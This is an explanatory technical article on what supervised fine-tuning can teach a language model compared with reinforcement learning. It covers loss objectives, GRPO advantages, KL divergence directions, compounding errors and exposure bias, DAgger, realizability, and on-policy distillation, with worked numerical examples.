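# What supervised fine-tuning can teach a language model compared with reinforcement learning

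## What do supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each train a model to do?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) are the two main methods of post-training, in which developers adapt a pretrained language model to tasks such as answering questions, writing code or solving mathematics problems. In SFT, the model learns to reproduce example answers, called demonstrations, written by a person or another model. In RL, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually run SFT first and RL second. RL costs more and goes wrong more easily, so it matters what it adds and whether better demonstrations could teach the same thing.

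Both methods start from a pretrained language model. The model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining sets these probabilities by having the model predict the next token over a vast body of text. To produce an answer, software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The result is a plausible continuation of the text, but it may not be a useful reply. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions.

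In RL, the model is called a policy and written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Given a prompt $x$, the policy assigns the $t$-th token of an answer $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ means all the earlier tokens in the answer. Multiplying the probabilities of all the answer's tokens gives $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of the whole answer.

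### The two objectives

SFT adjusts the parameters to make this loss as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

The loss for a prompt and its demonstration, drawn from the dataset $D$, is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each token of the demonstration. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6, so training mostly raises the probability of tokens that the model rated unlikely. The model predicts each token from the demonstrator's earlier tokens, not its own. The formula doesn't measure the quality of the answer, so a mistake or a digression counts as much as the step that solves the problem. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relates SFT to behavior cloning,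 the older practice of training a robot or a game-playing program to copy an expert's moves.

RL maximizes something else:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Here $y$ is a rollout, a complete answer sampled from the model, and $r(x,y)$ is its reward. The reward may be verifiable, meaning that an automatic check computes it, for instance by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running a program's tests. It may instead come from a reward model, a second model trained on human or AI judgments to score answers. Under this objective, two answers that get the same reward are equally good, even if their wording is completely different.

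Policy gradient algorithms, a type of RL, raise the log-probability of each rollout in proportion to its reward. SFT raises the log-probability of each demonstration in the same way, but with a constant weight of one. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Generalization of SFT* that SFT is exactly a policy gradient with an unusual reward.

### Advantage, and an example of GRPO

Raw rewards work poorly as weights for rollouts. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the wrong answer gets zero weight, so the model learns nothing directly from it. Most algorithms therefore weight each rollout by its advantage, which is its reward minus the model's average reward on that prompt.

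Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, estimates this average in a simple way. It samples a group of rollouts for one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes every token in the two correct attempts more likely and every token in the six wrong ones less likely, including tokens in any sound steps. If all eight attempts had succeeded or all eight had failed, every advantage would be zero and the problem would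 contribute nothing to the update.

The figures assume the standard deviation formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the group size. Dividing by one less than the group size gives +1.62 and −0.54, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that this choice affects the estimate. With one success in eight, the correct rollout would get +2.65, because the method divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks when nearly all attempts agree. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts this as a bias toward questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right.

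GRPO also limits how much an update can gain by moving a token's probability far from its value at the time of sampling. This limit comes from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO needs a second network to estimate the baseline, whereas GRPO calculates it from the group.

### KL divergence in two directions

Many RL runs subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence, which for two distributions $p$ and $q$ is

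$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence between the target distribution and the model's distribution is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Its value depends on which distribution comes first, because the average weights each answer by its probability under that distribution. The divergence is called "forward" when the target comes first and "reverse" when the model does.

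Suppose half the demonstrations of a problem use algebra and half use a diagram, while the model uses algebra 99% of the time and a diagram the other 1%. The forward KL, which averages over the demonstrations, is about 1.61, and the reverse KL, which averages over the model's own answers, is about 0.64. If the model stops using diagrams entirely, the forward KL becomes infinite, while the reverse KL rises only to about 0.69. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) gives the general result that forward KL grows without limit as the model's probability for any demonstrated kind of answer approaches zero.

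Forward and reverse KL both reach zero if a model matches its target exactly, but the choice between them matters when it can't. Forward KL then favors spreading probability over the full range of the target's answers (mode-covering), while reverse KL favors closely fitting one cluster of likely answers (mode-seeking). *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) illustrates this with a two-peaked teacher and a student that can form only one peak.

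SFT minimizes the forward KL from the demonstrations to the model. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, set out the algebra: the SFT loss equals that divergence plus the entropy of the demonstrations, which training cannot change. RL with a drift penalty of strength $\beta$ minimizes a reverse KL instead, to the target

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

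where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The target keeps the starting model's relative preferences among correct answers and multiplies the odds of correct against wrong ones. With a pass-or-fail reward and $\beta = 0.05$, a value that Chen and colleagues use, the multiplier is $e^{20}$, nearly 500 million. An answer to which the starting model gives zero probability stays at zero.

The reverse-KL description of RL applies only when the objective includes a KL penalty, and some runs omit it. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) drop the penalty in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* when they train on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Without it, every policy that always answers correctly reaches the same maximum, so the objective alone does not determine which of them the model learns.

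### Why SFT usually comes first

The usual order of SFT followed by RL owes much to InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues built at OpenAI in 2022. They hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good replies, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with these demonstrations. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to each of another 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Its loss for a pair of answers was $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred answer $y_w$ scores further above the rejected one $y_l$. Finally, they trained the model by RL with PPO on 31,000 prompts without human labels, using a KL penalty to keep it close to its SFT version.

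Contractors preferred the finished model's answers to the SFT baseline's about 73% of the time. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because the later stages drew on many human rankings that weren't used in SFT, and nobody spent the same labor on more or better demonstrations.

The question matters in practice because SFT is much easier to run. According to Wu and colleagues, RL requires heavy computation, careful tuning and an explicit reward, which many real tasks lack. When a dataset contains only good examples, with no scores or bad answers, they consider SFT the only option.

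### Four differences that comparisons mix

When a study sets "SFT" against "RL", at least four things usually change at once.

One difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL) is who writes the training answers. Demonstrations are off-policy data, which means that someone other than the model wrote them, and they cover the situations that the demonstrator got into. Rollouts are on-policy, which means that the model being trained wrote them. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses chess to explain the trade-off. Imitation is like watching a grandmaster, whose positions a novice will rarely reach, while RL is like playing one's own games with no coach and finding out only the result.

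Training methods differ in whether they penalize bad answers as well as in who writes the answers, and an experiment in *DeepSeekMath* partly separates these two factors. In online rejection sampling fine-tuning, the current model writes answers, a filter discards the incorrect ones, and the model learns to imitate the rest. This did better than imitating correct answers sampled beforehand from the starting model, so fresh on-policy data helped even without a penalty for errors. GRPO did better still, but it also used a reward model that graded answers by degree, so we can't attribute all of its lead to negative feedback.

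The two methods also differ in how much information each example can provide. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per rollout, and reaches that only when the model succeeds half the time. At the one-in-four success rate of the GRPO example, it carries 0.81 bits. The same essay puts next-token prediction at around three bits per token for most of pretraining. At that rate, a 1,000-token demonstration would provide about 3,000 bits, compared with at most eight for a group of eight rollouts. These figures are upper limits, as the essay cautions, and a model may learn far less.

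Morris and colleagues add that most of the bits in a demonstration are useless for the task because they record one writer's phrasing, which SFT can't distinguish from the method. To test this, they trained only 13 parameters of a seven-billion-parameter model. RL raised its GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, and SFT raised it to 83%. Even this comparison isn't clean, because the SFT runs used off-policy answers, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on the model's own outputs might give different results.

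A model can also get feedback on every token without imitating example answers. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes the answers and a teacher model scores each token.

| Method | Who writes the answers | Do bad answers count against the model? | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | A person or another model | No | A target for every token |
| Online rejection sampling fine-tuning | The model itself | No, training skips them | One check per answer |
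| GRPO | The model itself | Yes | One score per answer |
| On-policy distillation | The model itself | Yes, token by token | A teacher's grade for every token |

The table leaves out the amount of training data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, observe that a comparison on "the same data" often means only the same prompts. In their setup, RL sampled eight rollouts per prompt, while SFT saw one correct answer. Matching the prompts gave SFT about 15,000 answers. Matching the number of correct rollouts gave it 39,000, and matching the total number of rollouts, including wrong ones, gave it 138,000. On reasoning tasks outside mathematics, RL did better than SFT trained on about 15,000 answers, but SFT trained on 138,000 did as well as RL.

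*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports a similar reversal on a dataset with an average of 23 reference solutions per problem. RL solved more problems on a single try than SFT did when SFT used one solution per problem, but SFT using all the solutions solved more problems than RL at least once in 8 or 32 tries.

### Three meanings of "generalize"

Much of the dispute turns on which method generalizes better, and researchers use the word for different tests.

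Generalization can mean coping with new instructions for a familiar task. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, train models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". At test time, the prompt changes the commands so that 1 means up, 2 means down and so on. The puzzles are no harder, so a model that follows the prompt should still be able to solve them. Their other task is a card game where the player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings count as 10 in training and as 5 or 7 in the test.

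Generalization can mean solving harder versions of the task. Lin and colleagues train a model on a 6×6 grid with one box and test it on a 10×10 grid with two, or train it on four cards and test it on five. The instructions stay the same, but finding a solution takes a longer search.

Generalization can also mean transfer to other domains. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models on 20,480 mathematics examples, then test them on code, graduate-level science and instruction following. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) extends the test to tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversational question answering.

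A single test can mix these meanings. The claim that SFT memorizes came partly from a card game test that counts the face cards as 11, 12 and 13. This changes the rule and also introduces numbers larger than any in training, so Lin and colleagues class it as a mixed case. Ren and colleagues also distinguish acquiring an ability that carries over from retaining the abilities a model already had. A model that gets worse at following instructions after training on mathematics may have forgotten something rather than failed to learn enough.

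## Do mistakes compound when a model has trained only on correct examples?

Mistakes can compound after SFT, but this depends more on whether the model can reproduce its demonstrator's behavior than on how long the answer is. If it can, SFT should in theory do no worse on longer answers, and it has matched the demonstrator in experiments. Otherwise, errors can grow with length, and training on the model's own answers can help.

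### Exposure bias

In SFT, a model predicts each token of a demonstration from the correct tokens before it. When it writes its own answer, it continues from what it has written so far, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If a model writes "7 × 8 = 54" in the third line of a solution, it must continue from an error that no correct demonstration contains, and it has had little training in how to do that.

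*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows that next-token training is a form of behavior cloning. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is then added to the text. With these definitions, the next-token loss and the behavior cloning loss are the same up to a constant, so mathematical results about imitation in robotics and games also apply to language models.

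### How errors can grow with the square of the length

The standard argument about compounding errors comes from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010). Suppose a task takes $H$ steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the student's action at step $t$ differs from the demonstrator's, in the situations the demonstrator reaches, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over all steps.

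Until its first mistake, the student is still in the demonstrator's situations, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, its training offers no guarantee. In the worst case every remaining step goes wrong, at a cost of $H-t+1$. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon_t\,(H-t+1) \;\le\; H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon_t \;=\; H^2\varepsilon$$

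With $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this limit is 10. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected number of affected steps would be $H\varepsilon$, or 0.1.

The extra cost reaches 10 only if all the mistakes fall on the first step. If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum on the left is about 5. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example that gets close to this. Its formula fits a sequence of zeros and ones in which each symbol determines the next, so one slip makes every later symbol wrong until a second slip reverses the first. For the same $H$ and $\varepsilon$, the formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes.

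In real text, errors usually compound less than in the worst case. Arora and colleagues had the smallest version of GPT-2 continue 50-token prompts from Wikipedia articles, up to a total of 512 tokens, and used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on those articles as a stand-in for a perfect demonstrator. Errors accumulated faster than the text grew, and the paper describes the growth as near-quadratic. But the total error was only 39% higher than it would have been without compounding when the model sampled its tokens, and 61% higher when it always chose the most likely token. In the worst case, the total over several hundred tokens would be several hundred times the level without compounding.

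### DAgger and recoverable mistakes

Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to train the student on the situations its own actions lead to. The demonstrator first performs the task, and the student learns to copy it. The student then attempts the task, and the demonstrator labels each situation the student reached with the action the demonstrator would have taken there. The student retrains on these labeled situations and all the earlier data, then attempts the task again, and the cycle repeats.

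How much this helps depends on how much harm a single mistake can do. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the student acts for the first few steps and the demonstrator finishes the task. Letting the student act for one more step changes one action, which is wrong with probability $\varepsilon_t$ and, if wrong, adds at most $u$. Summed over all the steps, the student's total penalty exceeds the demonstrator's by at most $uH\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the student's own situations.

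In the example with 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the limit is 0.1 if a mistake affects only one step and 0.5 if the demonstrator needs five steps to recover. If a mistake can ruin the whole task, $u$ is 100 and the limit is back at 10. A good mathematician who notices a wrong sign in a derivation can often correct it in the next line, but the only copy of a file usually can't be restored once it's deleted.

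Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. A person demonstrated how to steer in a kart race, and a planning program demonstrated how to play Super Mario Bros. DAgger did better than earlier imitation methods in both games, but the demonstrator has to stay available throughout training. To train a language model this way, a person would have to read thousands of half-finished wrong answers and continue each one. Having another model do this is much more practical.

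### Why 0.99 to the power of 100 is misleading

In a simpler, popular version of the argument, if each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is entirely right with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, and a 1,000-token answer almost never is. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun among those who have speculated that compounding errors are a fundamental limitation of next-token prediction.

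The calculation assumes that every token is equally likely to be wrong, that errors are independent and that no error can be corrected. If the model corrects nine out of ten errors, the chance of a correct 100-token answer rises from 0.37 to 0.90. If only five of the tokens involve a real decision and the rest are nearly certain, the chance is 0.95 even without corrections. The calculation also assumes that each token is clearly right or wrong, but most questions have many acceptable answers, and a departure from the demonstration is often harmless.

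Current models don't behave as the formula predicts. Thinking Machines cites an eight-billion-parameter model that was trained on the answers of the much larger DeepSeek-R1-0528 and scores 86% on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems. If a solution takes 5,000 tokens and each token has an independent 1% chance of a fatal error, the model would get about one solution in $10^{22}$ right. A score of 86% would require a fatal error rate of about 3 in 100,000 tokens.

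The formula also gives no reason to prefer RL. A model trained by RL also writes one token at a time, so the same formula would apply to it. To do better, RL would have to lower the error rate or make the model better at recovering from errors, and SFT might do either too if the demonstrations include some mistakes and their corrections.

### When the student can represent the demonstrator

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argued that exposure bias is a failure to generalize, and that training on correct prefixes isn't a flaw in itself. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so maximizing a demonstration's probability means predicting each token from the demonstration's own prefix. A model with enough capacity could match the demonstrator's distribution exactly in this way, and the prefixes it generated would then have the same distribution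 as those it trained on.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, turned a similar idea into a theorem. They assume that the demonstrator is realizable, meaning that the student is able to represent its behavior exactly, and that training uses the log loss, as SFT does. For a demonstrator that always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that

$$J(\text{demonstrator}) - J(\text{student}) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

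with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $R$ is the largest total reward possible, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the student could learn, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The number of steps, $H$, doesn't appear. If $R$ is 1 and $8\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)$ is 800, then 10,000 demonstrations limit the loss to 0.08, whether the answers have a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand. The standard bound for behavior cloning has an additional factor of $H$.

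The factor disappears because SFT directly limits the chance that the student ever disagrees with the demonstrator. If the two run side by side, they follow the same path until they first disagree, so this chance is the same on the student's path as on the demonstrator's. The older analysis limited it by estimating the average error per step and multiplying by $H$. The log loss of a whole answer is the sum of its token losses, so SFT fits the distribution over whole answers and limits this chance without multiplying by $H$.

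The expected loss also depends on how large the total reward can be. The quadratic penalty arises when each step is scored separately, so that an early mistake in a 100-step task can lose up to 100 points. If only the final answer is scored, for one point, mistakes can lose at most that point, however early they come. With an error rate of 0.001 per step, the chance of any mistake in 100 steps is at most 0.1, so the expected loss is at most 0.1 points.

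The result is compatible with the earlier theorem, which takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues instead ask how many demonstrations a student needs, and this number doesn't have to grow with length. They assume that the set of possible policies doesn't grow with length, which is reasonable for language models because they use the same parameters at every step.

The guarantee is weaker when the demonstrator is random, as a language model is when it samples its answers. If the total reward is bounded, the loss still doesn't depend on length, but it shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many. Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on SFT across all problems that meet their conditions.

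Interaction can still help with particular problems. In a two-step example from Foster and colleagues, the demonstrator's first action is random in a complicated way, but the second action can make up for a bad first one. An offline student needs many demonstrations to copy the first action, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the easy correction.

Their experiments mostly fit the theory. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, students fell no further behind the demonstrator as episodes became longer. In a language task that involved closing a series of brackets in the right order, students did get worse with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrator, which had to be more complex to handle longer sequences and was therefore harder to represent.

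### When the student can't represent the demonstrator

A small model that learns from a much larger one may be unable to match it, whatever the training method. Rohatgi and colleagues study this case using the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two distributions over whole answers are. They show that next-token training with the log loss can produce a student whose distance from the demonstrator is about $H$ times that of the best available student, where $H$ is the answer length in tokens, even with more demonstrations. If the best student is at a distance of 0.0001, the trained one could be at roughly 0.01 for answers of 100 tokens and around 1 for answers of 10,000 tokens, which is large enough to make it useless.

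Part of the reason is that the log loss is very large for any demonstrated token to which the student assigns very low probability. The loss can therefore be lower for a student that spreads its probability widely at every step than for one that is nearly always right but gives almost no probability to something the demonstrator occasionally does. This tendency of forward KL is called mode covering.

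Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that every method that trains by adding up separate losses for each step must, in some cases, have error that grows in proportion to $H$. This includes some interactive methods related to DAgger. But in the example behind the proof, the best student's distance from the demonstrator is only $2^{-H}$. For 100 steps that is about $10^{-30}$, which is still negligible when multiplied by 100. The example also uses separate parameters for each step, unlike a language model. The proof therefore establishes a theoretical limit on next-token training but doesn't show that this limit hurts real models.

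A method that compares students on whole answers avoids the factor of $H$, although it is too expensive to compute in practice.

### An experiment with both kinds of demonstrator

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, test directly whether realizability matters. They improve a model with GRPO and use the result as the demonstrator. The student is the original model, which must be able to represent the demonstrator because the two differ only in their parameter values. They compare SFT on the demonstrator's answers with on-policy distillation from the same demonstrator. For two of the three tasks, they also try SFT on data from a source that the student probably can't represent.

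| Task | Student | Realizable demonstrator | Non-realizable demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | The student after RL | The dataset's own solutions |
| GSM8K | A small Llama 3.2 model with some reasoning training | The student after RL | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | The student after RL | None |

Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, for instance making 24 from 8, 3, 2 and 1 as 8 × 3 × (2 − 1). DeepScaleR is a set of about 40,000 mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues used two competition datasets, AIME and MATH, to test the models trained on it.

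On all three tasks, SFT on the realizable demonstrator's answers matched the demonstrator. On-policy distillation was no more accurate and learned no faster. SFT also needed far fewer samples than the original RL run. SFT did much worse when trained on answers from the other two sources. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp solves over 95% of GSM8K problems, but the student trained on its answers scored well below that.

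The same pattern held on Countdown puzzles with larger numbers than any in training. The students that learned from the RL-trained model did as well as their demonstrator, while the student that learned from the dataset's solutions did substantially worse. Students also forgot less when they learned from the realizable demonstrator. Their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by at most half a point, compared with more than two points for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the demonstrator.

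This result is good evidence against the idea that SFT fails simply because it never trains on the student's own mistakes. If compounding errors were the main problem, SFT should also have fallen behind on-policy distillation when the demonstrator was realizable. The result is weaker evidence that realizability explains the difference. An RL-trained version of the student writes in nearly the student's own style, so its answers may be easier to learn from for reasons unrelated to capacity. The experiment also needed RL to produce the demonstrator, so SFT copied a skill that RL had already developed.

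When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B by SFT on its own unfiltered answers, the model got worse at following instructions, even though a model can always represent its own output distribution. Thinking Machines suggests that each finite batch differs slightly from that distribution, so training on it moves the model away from where it started. The data then becomes off-policy, and errors start to accumulate. Theorems about how many demonstrations a student needs don't cover this problem, which comes from the training process.

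### Why the gap can arise in a single step

Zhang and colleagues also explain how SFT can fall short when mistakes can't compound. They treat the whole answer as one action ($H = 1$) and consider a prompt with three possible answers. The first is correct, but the student can't produce it. The student can produce the other two, one of which is correct and one wrong. The demonstrator gives the first answer 99% of the time and the other correct answer 1% of the time.

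Almost all the demonstrations are then useless to the student, because they show a correct answer that it cannot learn to give and don't indicate which of its own two options is right. After 100 demonstrations of this prompt, there is still a 37% chance that none has shown the right option, in which case the student can only guess. In general, the number of demonstrations needed is inversely proportional to how often the demonstrator gives an answer that the student could learn.

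Something like this could easily happen in mathematics. A strong model may solve a problem in three lines with a clever substitution, while a small model could solve it only by working through the cases one at a time. If the strong model almost never works through the cases, its solutions won't teach the small model to do so.

Interaction avoids the problem. The student tries each of its two options and asks how likely the demonstrator would be to give that answer. The replies are 1% and 0%, so the student can tell the two options apart.

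### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation works in a similar way, but with feedback on each token. Like DAgger, which partly inspired the Thinking Machines version, it trains the student in situations the student itself reaches. The demonstrator, now called the teacher, scores each of the student's tokens by the probability it would have given that token, whereas in DAgger it supplies the action it would have taken.

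The student first writes an answer to a prompt. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given to each token after the same prefix. The advantage of each token is then

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

and these advantages go into an ordinary policy gradient step. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the advantage is about −3.9. If both give it 0.9, the advantage is zero. On average, this training reduces the reverse KL from the student to the teacher at each token.

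Thinking Machines illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. A small student model treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it. Token-level grades can show where an answer went wrong, which a single pass-or-fail reward can't. But they don't measure whether the answer is correct, so the student isn't penalized for mistakes the teacher would also make.

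The method takes fairly little compute because the small student generates all the text and the large teacher only evaluates it. But it requires access to the teacher's token probabilities, whereas SFT needs only text from the teacher.

The best-known measurements come from Alibaba's technical report on its Qwen3 models, which Thinking Machines quotes. An SFT model trained on a teacher's answers scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Adding RL raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours, while adding on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU hours. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 55.6% with SFT alone, 61.3% with RL added and 63.3% with distillation added. But RL and distillation were both applied after SFT, and the comparison includes no model given more SFT for the same number of GPU hours.

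Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 demonstrations, after which it scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts then raised the score to 70%. From the trend in the SFT scores, the company estimated that SFT would need about two million demonstrations to reach 70%, and would use 9 to 30 times as much computation as on-policy distillation. The lower figure excludes the computation needed to generate the demonstrations.

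Nobody trained a model on two million demonstrations, so that part of the comparison is a projection. The two methods also used different teachers. The demonstrations came from QwQ-32B, while the teacher for on-policy distillation was actually Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model of the same size and family as the student. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, SFT did just as well as on-policy distillation when the student could represent the teacher, and this student could presumably represent Qwen3-8B. Some of the savings may therefore come from a more suitable teacher, which could be tested by running SFT on Qwen3-8B's answers.

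Another Thinking Machines experiment has the same gap. The company trained Qwen3-8B-Base by RL, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model by on-policy distillation. The copy reached the teacher's level in a seventh to a tenth of the training steps RL had taken. This shows that a model can learn a skill from a teacher much faster than it can discover that skill through RL, but SFT might have been just as quick.

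By 2026, developers had used on-policy distillation to help train several large models, including Qwen3 and MiMo-V2-Flash. How well it works depends on the teacher. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter student with two seven-billion-parameter teachers. The student's average score on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, but only to 27.1% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

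For each teacher, Zhang and colleagues also estimated how far short in accuracy a student could fall while still earning nearly the best possible grades. This maximum shortfall was much smaller when Skywork-OR1-Math-7B was the teacher.

The student's limitations matter too. A simple geometric model with one teacher and two kinds of student illustrates this. An answer is a point on a plane and is correct if its height is zero or more. The teacher's answers cluster around a point two units to the left and two units up. If the student can move up and down but not sideways, it copies the teacher's height and is correct 98% of the time. If it can move only along a diagonal, where going up also means going right, the closest it can get to the teacher is the origin, and it is correct only half the time. A teacher's grades help when the habits the student can't copy have little to do with getting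 the answer correct.

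## What does a model miss if it is never shown a wrong answer?

SFT on correct answers makes wrong answers less likely, because probabilities sum to one and raising the probability of one answer lowers that of the others. But it also lowers the probability of every correct answer that nobody demonstrated, because the training data doesn't distinguish these from wrong answers. Better demonstrations can supply much of this missing information, for instance by including errors and their corrections. Demonstrating when to admit ignorance is harder, because the right reply depends on which questions the particular model can answer correctly.

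### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A is correct and appears in the demonstration, B is correct but doesn't appear, and C is wrong. The model gives each answer a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. An SFT step raises the demonstrated answer's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other answer's logit in proportion to that answer's probability. Now suppose RL gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If C has a probability of 0.5, the mean reward is also 0.5. On average, an RL step changes each answer's logit in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the mean.

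| Answer | Probability | SFT step | Average RL step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, demonstrated | 0.2 | +0.8 | +0.10 |
| B: correct, not demonstrated | 0.3 | −0.3 | +0.15 |
| C: wrong | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

SFT lowers the probability of B, a correct answer, while RL raises it. SFT lowers the probability of C, a wrong answer, more than B's, but only because C was more likely to begin with. If B had started at 0.5 and C at 0.3, SFT would have lowered B's probability more.

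Losing B may do no harm on this prompt, since A is correct and repeated SFT steps make it nearly certain. Losing B does matter if A relies on a method that the model can't carry out reliably, or if the method behind B works better on other prompts.

RL can raise B without penalizing C. If training reinforces only the model's own correct answers, the average step for A, B and C is still (+0.10, +0.15, −0.25). Penalizing only the wrong answers gives the same average. SFT on the model's own correct answers would also raise both A and B, because the demonstrations would include three of B for every two of A. In this example, then, SFT lacks the information that B is correct, which more demonstrations or a correctness check could supply.

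With only a few samples, however, rewards and penalties have different effects. Rewarding a single sample of A lowers the probability of B, exactly as SFT does, and makes A more likely to be sampled again. Penalizing a single sample of C raises the probabilities of both A and B, in proportion to their current values.

### Are wrong answers necessary in principle?

Yoav Goldberg (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that learners in general benefit from negative feedback. A demonstrator chooses which examples the learner sees, so a careless demonstrator can leave out the ones that would rule out a mistaken idea. A learner that can propose its own answers and be told when they are wrong can test the idea itself.

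Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) give a simple case of this problem in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. A learner considers two rules for yes-or-no questions: only "no" is acceptable, or both answers are. If the first rule is true, every demonstrated answer is "no", which fits both rules. A learner that maximizes the likelihood of the demonstrations can then choose the second rule and answer "yes" to new questions. The paper proves that such a learner can be wrong on almost every new question, however many demonstrations it gets.

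But they also show that a different learner can succeed with correct demonstrations alone. In the example, this learner answers "no", which is acceptable under both rules. More generally, it keeps a weight for every candidate rule and gives the answer whose accepting rules have the most total weight. After each demonstration, it discards the rules that reject the demonstrated answer and doubles the weight of those that accept that answer but reject the learner's own. With a million candidate rules, it makes fewer than 20 mistakes, though nobody tells it which of its answers were wrong.

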